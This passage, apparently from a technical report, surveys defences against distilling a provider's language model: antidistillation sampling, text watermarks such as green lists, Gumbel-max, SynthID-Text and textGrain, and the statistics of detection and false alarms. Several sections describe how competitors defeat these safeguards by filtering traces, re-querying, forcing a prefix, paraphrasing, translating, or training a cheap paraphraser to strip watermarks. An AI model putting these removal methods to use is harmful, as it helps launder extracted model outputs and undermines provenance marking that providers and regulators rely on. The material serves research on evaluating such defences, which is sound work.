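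Deleting the anchors should hurt a student if it learns to rely on the same sentences as its teacher. Hartman and colleagues compared the two models' rankings of sentences in 128 mathematics traces. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it. So distillation passes on some of the pattern, but most of the agreement was there beforehand. They report that deleting the anchors consistently weakened students of up to 3 billion parameters while preserving the teacher's performance.

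They regard the deleted sentences as redundant because those sentences add no facts or calculations. That is reasonable for someone who wants to follow a solution, but a customer watching an agent needs the sentences that state a plan, express doubt or identify a mistake. The method seems to remove most of a visible trace's value for oversight, and unlike a summary, the edited trace may look complete.

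### Cleaning up the traces

Most of these tests assume a competitor that sends each prompt once and trains on every response. *The Distillation Game* (2026) criticises this assumption, because a real competitor can filter the data or give more weight to the useful parts. Libon and colleagues show how much the assumption matters for antidistillation sampling. They describe an attacker by the number of queries it can send, the number of different prompts it has, and what the API lets it do.

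They repeated Savani's set-up with 5,231 GSM8K prompts, at settings where the teacher still scored at least 70%. At the strongest of these, the teacher lost about 20% and the student about 40%. They then made the attacker gradually more capable:

1. It deletes repeated characters, lines and phrases before training. This needs no extra queries, and it lifted the student above its score without distillation at every setting. Before the clean-up, the stronger settings had left it below that score.
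2. It asks again, up to twice, when an answer is wrong. With at least twice as many queries as prompts, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings.
3. It makes every response begin with the word "First", which some APIs allow. This added about 5 percentage points, and with enough queries the student recovered almost completely at all the settings.

A single word helps because it makes the teacher's next words more predictable, and antidistillation sampling has little effect when they are highly predictable. Providers can close this route, and Anthropic has done so on recent Claude models. Stopping customers from repeating a question is harder. Libon and colleagues point out that honest customers will also ask again when a defence makes their answers worse, so a stronger defence makes the attacker's repeated queries look more normal.

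The attacker had to know which answers were wrong. Wrong answers are easy to identify for GSM8K, which comes with solutions, and for programs with tests, but much harder for an essay or an open research question.

Rewritten traces have resisted countermeasures better. When Ma and colleagues paraphrased theirs with Parrot, a small program, the Qwen2.5-1.5B student's GSM8K score fell further, from 13.6% to 6.4%. A training method that gives more weight to key steps didn't help the student either. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), a defence that disturbs the style of the traces survived DIPPER, a stronger paraphraser that rewrites whole paragraphs and can reorder their sentences.

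These attacks are still fairly weak. Ma's rewritten traces keep the logic and the correct answer, so a competitor could ask a capable open model to restate them in plain language. Javaheri and colleagues succeeded with expanded summaries, which suggests that this might work, since a summary contains less of the reasoning than a full trace in difficult language.

Altering the text may also do little against a competitor that wants to copy the teacher's grading ability. *JudgeStealer* (2026) tested a defence that retrains the teacher's last layer to make its outputs harder to imitate. The defence had little effect on how well this ability could be copied, and for one of the models, accuracy changed by at most 0.007.

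### After reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues also tested whether antidistillation sampling still protects a model when the competitor adds RL. They used three strengths on a Qwen2.5-0.5B student, which cost the teacher 10%, 30% and 86% of its accuracy, and repeated the two milder ones on Llama-3.2-3B. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests:

| What the student imitated first | Qwen before RL | Qwen after RL | Llama before RL | Llama after RL |
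|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Normal traces | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Teacher 10% worse | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Teacher 30% worse | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Teacher 86% worse | 13.1% | 34.3% | | |

For Qwen, RL closed the gap at the two milder strengths but not at the highest, where the teacher was writing mostly nonsense. Javaheri and colleagues take this as support for their warning about tests without RL, but the table supports a weaker conclusion because, after RL, normal traces had improved the Qwen student by only 0.3 points over no distillation. A defence therefore had almost no benefit to remove.

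The Llama student did benefit from normal traces, and for it the defence still worked after RL. The student then scored 5.6 points lower with the mildly altered traces than with normal ones, and slightly lower than with RL alone. The second comparison is rough because the RL-only score seems to come from an earlier run on easier problems. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may have had a worse teacher. That would still protect the provider, but its customers would also be using the worse model.

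They doubt that any company would accept a 10% loss of accuracy, and weaker settings gave no protection with the Llama model. Before RL, it scored 18.4% and 18.7% at the two weakest settings, compared with 18.5% with normal traces. Savani's result, in which the teacher lost one point of accuracy and the student lost nine, therefore doesn't hold for every pair of models, and a provider can't know in advance which student a competitor will train.

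## How does a text watermark work, and how certain is a detection?

The provider uses a secret key to influence the model's word choices slightly, and a detector with the same key can later find the pattern. A text watermark works the same way whichever student model a competitor trains, because it isn't meant to spoil the training. Detection often works on a few hundred words of ordinary prose. In short programs, the pattern is so faint that a detector does little better than guessing, and false alarms can be far more common than advertised.

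### Counting green words

The simplest scheme to follow comes from Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. The software does the following before the model writes each token:

1. It combines the secret key with the preceding token, or several preceding tokens, to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator picks a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, as "green". The other tokens are "red". A different preceding token produces a different green list.
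3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token, and the model draws its next token from the adjusted probabilities.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 25%, a δ of 2 would raise it to 71%. A cruder version forbids red tokens. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains that this can harm the text where the model has little choice, because the only sensible next word may be red.

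The detector doesn't need the language model. It works out the green list again at each position, counts the green tokens and computes a score, which *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, gives as

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens checked, G is the number of those that are green, and γ is the green share. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

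Take a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25. Chance gives 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.12. If the detector finds 90, z is 40/6.12, or 6.5. If every token in unmarked text were an independent draw, a count this high would occur about once in 1.5 billion passages. (The bell curve that people usually use with z-scores gives one in 30 billion, but it is inaccurate so far from the average.)

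The provider chooses the score at which the detector reports a watermark. A threshold of z = 2.33, or about 65 green tokens in this example, should give a false positive rate of 1%. *BiMark* (2025) notes that the share of marked passages the detector misses is a separate rate, which depends on how predictable the text was.

Longer passages are easier to judge because z grows with the square root of the length. If 45% of the tokens are green, as in the example, 50 tokens give a z of 3.3 and 800 give 13. A larger δ also raises z, but makes the writing somewhat worse. With δ = 2 and beam search, which compares several continuations as it generates text, Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average z above 5 in 35 tokens.

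### Leaving the probabilities unchanged

The green list changes the model's probabilities, so the model sometimes writes a word it would not otherwise have chosen. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed avoiding this by changing only the source of the random numbers that a model uses to choose among likely tokens. The provider derives them from the key and the preceding tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The game is just as fair, but someone who compares the moves with pi can tell that its digits determined them.

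In Aaronson's scheme, which researchers call Gumbel-max, each candidate token w gets a number u(w) between 0 and 1 from the key, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

u(w)^(1/p(w))

where p(w) is the model's probability for that token. Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities say it should. The detector adds up −log(1 − u) for the tokens in a text. This averages 1 per token in unmarked text, and more in marked text because tokens with a high u tend to win. For tokens to which the model gave a probability of 50%, the average is 1.5.

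"Unchanged" applies to a single response averaged over keys. But a provider uses one key for many responses, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) notes that this makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described in Nature in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, picks each token through a tournament. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, sets out the steps:

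1. The software draws 2^m candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, where m is the number of keys. Nine keys mean 512 candidates, many of them the same token.
2. For each key, it computes a g-value of 0 or 1 for every candidate from the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. In each round, which has its own key, the candidate with the higher g-value advances, and chance settles ties.
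4. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

The average g-value is ½ in unmarked text and higher in marked text. How much higher depends on how often two different tokens meet. If both candidates in a match are the same token, the key can't change anything. If they differ, there is a ¾ chance that at least one has a g-value of 1. So after one round the winner has a g-value of 1 with probability

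½ + (1 − C)/4

where C is the chance that two draws produce the same token. For an even choice between two words, this comes to 62.5%. When the model is 99% sure of one word, it is 50.5%, barely above chance.

SynthID-Text also leaves a token unmarked if the same preceding tokens have already occurred in the response, which helps keep the average distribution unchanged. According to Nature Asia, a second mode slightly reduces quality to make the mark stronger.

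Google tested the quality-preserving mode on live users of its Gemini chatbot. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for nearly 20 million marked and unmarked responses and found no significant difference. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the test itself, published only aggregate results, and tested a mode that should preserve quality by design. Their own test of the public version on two open models agrees with Google's result for prose, since the watermark changed the writing no more than a different random seed did. The Gemini test shows that the method is practical for a large service, but user ratings don't measure how reliably a detector finds the mark.

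*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes OpenAI's textGrain, a newer design from October 2026, as a cross between the green list and Gumbel-max. textGrain divides the vocabulary into groups, keeps the average probabilities unchanged, and limits how much of the model's randomness the key can replace. The remaining randomness keeps repeated answers varied but weakens the signal available to the detector.

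### Why code and mathematics carry little of the mark

All of these schemes require more than one plausible next token. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", after which only "4" is correct. If the model gives a red token a probability of 99.9%, a δ of 2 raises the combined probability of the green tokens only from 0.1% to 0.7%. In Gumbel-max, a token with a probability of 100% adds 1 to the detector's sum on average, the same as a token in unmarked text.

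Nemecek and colleagues measured the effect with SynthID-Text. They had each model answer 500 open-ended questions and write ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems, with and without the watermark. Their detector used the average g-value, with a threshold set to flag 1% of the unmarked outputs.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
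| Marked prose detected, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Separation, prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Separation, code | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Marked programs that passed their tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed their tests | 61.4% | 63.8% |

Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell those apart. The programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than one in a hundred reached 200 tokens. A large codebase would give a detector more text to test, though most of it would still be predictable.

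These detection rates for prose are low partly because the passages are short. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar detector in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* and found the SynthID-Text mark in 97.8% of 1,000-token passages, though a different model generated them.

OpenAI reports better results for textGrain on short prose. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found about 80% of marked psychology passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, with a target false positive rate of 1%. OpenAI says detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics.

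In theory, textGrain should struggle here. The model's uncertainty at a position can be defined as 1 minus the probability of its most likely token. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, in a fully marked text of n tokens, the basic form of textGrain is detectable only if this uncertainty is well above 1/√n, whereas Gumbel-max only needs it to be well above 1/n. For 10,000 tokens, these limits are around 1% and 0.01%. They are only orders of magnitude, and a more elaborate version of textGrain narrows the difference. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures. The proof and OpenAI's claim could both be true, because the uncertainty in ordinary prose is far above either limit.

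One response is to mark and count only the tokens where the model has a real choice. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposed this for green lists in code, and according to Nemecek and colleagues it largely restores the correctness lost when every token is marked. But detection still depends on the code having enough of these tokens.

This makes it harder for a provider to catch distillation, since the campaigns against Claude mostly sought coding and other agentic work. The explanations around a program can still carry a watermark. A full reasoning trace would probably carry a much better one, because it is long and can be worded in many ways. But providers hide these traces, so the two defences conflict to some extent.

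A watermark too weak to detect in any single program could be obvious in a large enough collection of the outputs a distiller gathers. Suppose predictable code contains 26% green tokens instead of the 25% expected by chance. The z-score is 0.33 for 200 tokens, which is too low to indicate a watermark, but 23 for a million tokens. The higher score is evidence of a watermark only if nothing else caused the extra percentage point. The detector would also have to count repeated phrases only once, and the provider would need to obtain the competitor's dataset or find traces of the watermark in the student model.

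### How often does the detector raise a false alarm?

Unmarked text can easily produce a high z too. The formula for z assumes that tokens in unmarked text fall on the green lists at random, but ordinary text is full of common phrases. If a key happens to put many of the words that often follow "the" on the green list, English text in general will contain more green tokens than chance would produce. Over a million tokens, even a small excess makes z enormous.

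Dao and colleagues show that an advertised false positive rate can hide much higher rates for some keys. Suppose 90% of possible keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag 10% of it. The average false positive rate is 1%, but a provider that has drawn one of the bad keys will wrongly flag 10% of human texts for as long as it uses that key.

They tested 1,000 keys for each scheme on 12 collections of unmarked text, most with 10,000 passages each. They set the detectors to a nominal false-positive rate of 1% and called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of the passages in a collection. The table gives the share of bad keys on each scheme's worst collection. It also shows how often the detectors found a watermark in 1,000 tokens of marked text, at the usual threshold and at the much stricter one that Dao and colleagues recommend.

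| Scheme | Bad keys | Marks found, usual threshold | Marks found, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 14.7% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Gumbel-max | 14.7% | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| SynthID-Text (average g-value) | 5.1% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| textGrain (their reimplementation) | 4.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The strict threshold sets the nominal rate at 0.0025%, which is 0.5% of 0.5%. If the average over all keys is that low, at most one key in 200 can have a false positive rate above 0.5%, because more such keys would push the average above 0.0025%. In the 200-token example, the detector would need about 75 green tokens instead of 65. With this threshold, none of the schemes in the table had any bad keys. The stricter threshold makes the detector miss slightly more watermarked text in long passages, and the increase is larger in short ones.

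The worst result was for a more sophisticated SynthID-Text detector that uses a trained scoring model. No formula gives its false positive rate, so the provider has to set the threshold by running the detector on a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues used ordinary web text for this. The detector then performed well on similar web text, but on Python code all 1,000 keys were bad. With the average key, it flagged over a third of the unmarked programs. The strict threshold can't fix this because calculating it requires a formula for the false positive rate.

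Dao and colleagues think Google uses a detector of this type but couldn't confirm it. A provider that planned to test code could also calibrate its detector on code. But anyone who accuses a competitor based on watermarked programs should first show how often the detector, using the provider's own key, flags programs that people wrote.

Even if a false positive rate of 1% is accurate, the share of flagged passages that really carry a mark depends on how common marked passages are among those checked. With OpenAI's detection rate of 80%, that share is about 99% if half of the checked passages are marked, but only 45% if one in a hundred is. In the second case, among 10,000 passages, the detector would find 80 of the 100 marked ones and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 unmarked ones.

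A correct detection also isn't enough evidence for a provider to accuse a customer. Anthropic says its watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved in writing a text, and that it contains no information about the user. People publish Claude's writing all over the web, so watermarked text in a competitor's dataset may not have come from the API. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a separate key, which would identify which customer a text came from. Anthropic's description rules this out for its own watermark, but outsiders can't check how it manages its keys.

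### Which providers watermark text, and why?

OpenAI had a working text watermark years before it released one. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 report from The Wall Street Journal that the tool had been ready for about a year. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI confirmed that the tool existed and said that it had prioritised audio and images. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI was cautious because people could easily get around the watermark by translating a text or having another model rewrite it, and because it might unfairly affect non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. Even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms across a huge number of texts.

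OpenAI also had a commercial reason for holding back. Willison (2024) quotes a passage from the Journal describing two surveys from April 2023. People worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

European law has since reduced that disadvantage by requiring every provider to mark its output. Under the EU's AI Act, new systems have had to mark generated content in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, and the law firm Bristows gives 2 December as the deadline for systems already on the market. The law doesn't prescribe watermarks. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) also covers methods such as metadata and keeping logs. But three of the largest providers now use them:

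| Provider | Scheme | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 |
| Anthropic | a version of SynthID-Text | supported Claude models worldwide, including the API and cloud partners; always on |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU; API customers anywhere can switch it on |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not present their watermarks as a defence against distillation. Anthropic says it introduced its watermark to comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* gives the same reason. Google had no AI Act deadline to meet in 2024, but Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) mentions the harm that people might do with generated content, by accident or on purpose. The idea does appear in research, since *TextSeal2* (2026) cites a paper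 on an earlier scheme, TextSeal, with "distillation protection" in its title.

Which responses a provider watermarks matters more than why it watermarks them. Because of European law, Anthropic marks API responses whether or not the customer wants it, so a distiller now collects marked text. OpenAI's API leaves the watermark off by default, and a distiller has no reason to turn it on.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the watermark if the customer changes certain sampling settings, such as the temperature. A distiller could change these settings with one line of code, but would have to use one of these older, weaker models as the teacher.

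Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a watermark is present, because Anthropic and OpenAI give only approved organisations access to their detectors. Desyatirikov tried to find Claude's watermark without the key. A published test found nothing in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. Desyatirikov then had the model write a 40-digit number and choose one of four fruits. With a watermark, changing the last digit should shift the choice in a consistent way. On Fable, the share of answers naming the fruit the model chose most often varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had not yet marked.

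That alone wasn't conclusive, since an open model without a watermark varied by 59 points in a similar test. Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added the watermark to the other two models. Sonnet 5 now varied by 47 points, in a pattern close to Fable's, but Haiku 4.5 still hardly varied. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm it.

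Anthropic began watermarking text with models released after 2 August 2026, too late for the largest campaigns it has reported. The 151 million exchanges that it attributes to Alibaba took place from May to July, so they contain no watermark to detect.

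## Does a watermark survive paraphrasing and deliberate removal?

The text watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use can survive light editing, but a thorough rewrite by another language model usually removes them from a passage of ordinary length. Newer watermarks, which mark the meaning of sentences instead of the choice of words, survive rewriting much better. None of the three companies uses these newer watermarks, and attacks designed to defeat them already succeed on a substantial share of texts.

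Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024) give the most useful ranking of the threats in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*. They watermarked passages of up to 512 tokens from Llama-3.1-70B with the Gumbel-max scheme, attacked them in several ways, and ran a detector with a 1% false positive rate.

| Attack | Marks removed |
|---|---|
| Swapped words, synonyms, contractions | under 20% |
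| Rewriting by Llama-2-7B | 61.8% |
| Rewriting by GPT-3.5 | 86.1% |
| Rewriting by Qwen2.5-7B, trained to defeat this watermark | 97.3% |

### Light editing and translation

In the green-list scheme, the preceding tokens determine which tokens are green, so changing one token also changes the lists for the next few and destroys the evidence those tokens carried. If each list depends on the four preceding tokens, a token still counts as evidence only if it and those four are unchanged. An editor who changes 10% of the tokens at random therefore leaves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of them usable as evidence, and one who changes 25% leaves only 24%.

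Making the list depend on fewer tokens would help, but *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this lowers the quality of the text.

The measurements fit this arithmetic reasonably well. *DMark* (2025) reports that after edits to 10% of the tokens, detection was 45 to 53% for two standard schemes, at a false positive rate of 1%. These tests used diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right, and a scheme designed for them kept detection at 95 to 97%. Rijo's article on OpenAI's textGrain reports that detection drops to 17% after 25% of the words change. Editing is therefore a weak threat only when it is very light, and the figure of under 20% for Gumbel-max should give a provider little reassurance.

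A competitor has little reason to swap in synonyms, though. *Vaporizer* (2026) compared several attacks and found that this method removed fewer watermarks than rewriting with a neural model and damaged the text more. A student model trained on the result would also learn the awkward synonyms.

Translation is more drastic than paraphrasing, because a French version of an English answer shares almost no tokens with it. If the text is translated back into English, the translator chooses the words. A competitor may want its training text in another language anyway, and then removing the watermark takes no extra work.

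Few recent studies give detection rates after translation, so translation's place in the ranking is uncertain. *DualGuard* (2025), which proposes a scheme to resist both removal and forgery, reports a separation between marked and unmarked text above 0.95 after GPT-4.1 translated the marked text into Chinese and back. A detector with that separation can still miss many marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) also reports good results against translation, for a scheme that considers the meaning of the context when marking each token.

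### Rewriting by another model

Within months of the first green-list paper, researchers saw that paraphrasing could defeat watermark detection. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built the paraphraser DIPPER and used it to show how easily a rewrite evades detection. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, had a model paraphrase the same text repeatedly and thought the text got only slightly worse. According to *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023), five rounds cut detection of the green-list mark from 97% to 15% at a false positive rate of 1%.

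*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, by the inventors of the green list, is more hopeful. *SemTrace* (2026) summarises the reliability studies as showing that some evidence of the watermark can survive moderate rewriting if the detector sees enough text.

*SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) and *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) both report benchmarks in which a strong rewrite defeats word-based watermarks, but their results for weaker rewrites differ widely. Both teams had Qwen3-1.7B continue 500 news articles and then passed the watermarked text through several paraphrasers. Pegasus and Parrot rephrase one sentence at a time, while DIPPER and the general-purpose models can reorganise the whole text. The table gives the share of watermarked texts that the detector still found at a false positive rate of 1%.

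| Scheme | Tested by | Unedited | Pegasus | Parrot | DIPPER | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Gumma and colleagues | 99.6% | 80.4% | 88.4% | 45.4% | 10.6% (Qwen3.8-27B) |
| Green list | Li and colleagues | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% (GPT-3.5) |
| SynthID-Text | Gumma and colleagues | 99.8% | 59.2% | 70.6% | 19.2% | 11.2% (Qwen3.8-27B) |
| SynthID-Text | Li and colleagues | 98.0% | 15.4% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 3.2% (GPT-3.5) |

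The two teams' figures are much closer for some of the newer schemes that both tested, so the gap probably comes from how each team set up the word-based watermarks, for example how strongly it favoured green tokens. If so, a provider can make its watermark much more resistant to weak paraphrasers by choosing its settings well, but only slightly more resistant to a capable model told to reword everything.

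These tests used small models and public versions of SynthID-Text, so Google's and Anthropic's own watermarks may do somewhat better or worse. They seem unlikely to do much better, because rewriting replaces the word choices that carry the mark. In WaterPark, a 2025 benchmark of ten schemes on three models, a single rewrite by ChatGPT cut detection to below 30% for every scheme, according to *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026).

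Tamim and Khan's own detector found the green-list mark in only nine of the 30 marked texts before the attack, and paraphrasing then removed every mark it had found. The 100 successful removals are all rewrites of those nine texts, so the result mainly shows how few marks the detector could find in the first place.

Repeated rewriting removes more of the watermark. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested its watermark, which is built into an open model, by rewriting 200-token passages with Qwen3.5-9B. The detection rate was 32% after one rewrite and 17% after three, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

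How much meaning a paraphrase preserves is harder to measure. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) scored similarity from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Paraphrases by Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.63 against their originals, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt. The paraphrases cut detection of the paper's watermark to 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another. This kind of score suits essays better than training data for a reasoning model, because changing one number in a proof makes the example wrong but barely changes the score.

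### Training a model to remove the mark

A competitor that knows which watermarking scheme a provider uses can train a paraphraser to remove the watermark. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas did this without the provider's key or any of its watermarked text. They watermarked text with their own keys, then trained small models on it to favour rewrites that lost the mark but stayed close to the original.

The training took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost under $10. Paraphrasers trained on one scheme also removed at least 94.3% of the marks that the other schemes left in text from Llama-2-13B. A provider therefore gains little by keeping the details of its scheme secret, at least if the scheme works token by token, as all of these did.

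The better removal didn't make the writing worse, according to a language model that rated the trained Qwen model's text 0.846 for quality and GPT-3.5's 0.837. But the judge was a small model, and Diaa, Aremu and Lukas call this kind of rating noisy. They also left out programs and question answering, which are closer to what distillers collect.

### Longer text helps only while some of the mark remains

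Rewriting often weakens a watermark without erasing it, and a detector can make up for this with more text. In the earlier example of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, the marked text had a green share of 45%. If rewriting lowers that share to 30%, the detector finds 60 green tokens where chance would give 50, and z falls from 6.5 to 10/6.12, or 1.6. Unmarked text reaches that score about one time in twenty.

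The number of tokens needed for a given z is

T = z² × γ(1 − γ) / (g − γ)²

where g is the green share in the text. For z = 4 this gives:

| Green share | Excess over chance | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20 points | 75 |
| 35% | 10 points | 300 |
| 30% | 5 points | 1,200 |
| 26% | 1 point | 30,000 |
| 25% | none | no length is enough |

Rewriting cut the excess to a quarter of its original size, so the detector needs sixteen times as much text. Mixing marked text with other text has the same effect. If one in four of a dataset's tokens comes from marked text, the dataset's green share is also 30%.

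A trained paraphraser aims for the case in the last row. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas print one passage about *Don Quixote* with its tokens coloured. The original has 163 green tokens and 36 red ones, an ordinary rewrite has 125 and 69, and the trained model's rewrite has 81 and 78. If half of the vocabulary was green, the scores are about 9.0, 4.0 and 0.2. Extending the last text would not raise its score, unless the small surplus of green tokens is due to the watermark and not to chance.

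Their averages suggest that a trace often remains. Before rewriting, marked text reached the 1% threshold after about 170 tokens. At around 500 tokens, the detector's p-value, which is the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high, was about 0.10 after an ordinary rewrite and 0.4 after a rewrite by the trained model. Complete removal would give 0.5. If the remaining bias stayed constant, the detector would need very roughly 1,600 tokens after an ordinary rewrite and 42,000 after a trained one to reach the same threshold. The mark would therefore be too weak to detect reliably in a single essay, but a distiller's dataset of a billion tokens would contain far more text than the detector needs.

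Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, therefore want researchers to report results for single texts and for collections separately. They add that weak signals add up only if the samples are sufficiently independent. More text also stops helping below a certain signal strength, because with some keys even unmarked English has a small excess of green tokens. The provider has to measure that excess beforehand to tell it apart from a faint watermark.

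### Marks in the meaning of sentences

If rewriting replaces words but keeps the meaning, a watermark in the meaning should survive it. Gumma and colleagues do this in a fairly simple way:

1. For each new sentence, the provider's model writes 64 candidates.
2. A second model, the encoder, turns each candidate into a vector, a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors.
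3. The secret key fixes a direction among these vectors. The software keeps the candidate that brings the text as a whole closest to that direction.
4. To check a text, the detector adds up the vectors of its sentences and measures how well the sum fits the secret direction.

In symbols, the score is

Z = (ω · A) / ‖A‖

where A is the sum of the sentence vectors, ‖A‖ is its length and ω is the secret direction. For unmarked text, Z behaves like the z-score of the green list. In one of the tests, marked text averaged 4.4. After Qwen3.8-27B had rewritten it completely, it still averaged 3.1, and the threshold for a false positive rate of 1% was about 2.6.

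Sentence order doesn't matter to SemField's detector because it adds up the results from all the sentences. Earlier schemes failed because they relied on order. In SemStamp, each sentence determines which meanings count as marked in the next one, so a paraphraser that splits or merges sentences disrupts the sequence. Li and colleagues found that a rewrite by GPT-3.5 reduced SemStamp's detection rate from 91% to 22%, even at a false positive rate of 5%. Their own scheme, AliMark, is designed to undo splits and merges before testing the text. *SAMark* (2026) removes the dependence between sentences, as SemField does.

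Gumma and colleagues tested these schemes on the same news articles, at a false positive rate of 1%. SemField-PL is the variant of their scheme in which the first sentence determines whether the text should point in the secret direction or the opposite one.

| Scheme | What it marks | Unedited | DIPPER | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | words | 99.8% | 19.2% | 11.2% |
| AliMark | meaning | 99.4% | 47.4% | 37.0% |
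| k-SwordStamp | meaning | 94.8% | 74.5% | 56.0% |
| SAMark | meaning | 86.2% | 69.5% | 60.2% |
| SemField-PL | meaning | 99.6% | 85.8% | 76.0% |

This is a large improvement, but inventors tend to get better results for their own schemes than other people do. *PMark* (2025) reports detection rates above 75% for one version of its scheme after GPT-3.5 had rewritten whole paragraphs. Li and colleagues found rates of 20 to 29% for PMark against the same rewriter, though they may have tested a different version.

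The paraphrasers in the table also weren't designed to remove a watermark carried by the meaning. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, designed an attack for this purpose. It uses a public encoder in place of the provider's to find rewrites that keep the content but shift the sentence vectors as far as possible. They count a removal as successful only if the rewrite keeps at least 90% of the content by their measure. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack's success rate ranged from 32.6% of texts for SAMark, the most resistant of the four schemes, to 47.9% for the least resistant. DIPPER had succeeded on only 18.7% of SAMark's texts, so tests with ordinary paraphrasers had made SAMark look considerably safer than it was.

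Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum used what they learned to build k-SwordStamp, which marks units smaller than a sentence. The best attack they tried without access to the detector succeeded on 10.8% of its texts. An attacker with the detector and the secret key succeeded on 39.7%, and the main difficulty was still keeping the content intact. This is the most convincing robustness result so far, because the same people built the scheme and attacked it seriously. They published it two months before SemField appeared, so SemField hasn't been tested against their attack.

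The main drawback is that generating 64 candidates for every sentence takes far more computation per response, although the candidates can share some of it. Using fewer candidates weakens the mark. When Li and colleagues reduced AliMark's candidates from 64 to 8, its detection rate after DIPPER fell from 61.6% to 25.4% on book summaries, at a false positive rate of 5%. This trade-off may be why the large providers have stayed with marks in the words, which need almost no extra computation.

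These schemes also require that the model be free to choose between sentences with different meanings. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) found that existing sentence-level watermarks perform poorly on tasks such as translation even before anyone paraphrases the output. Code and mathematics presumably pose the same difficulty.

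### Is removal always possible?

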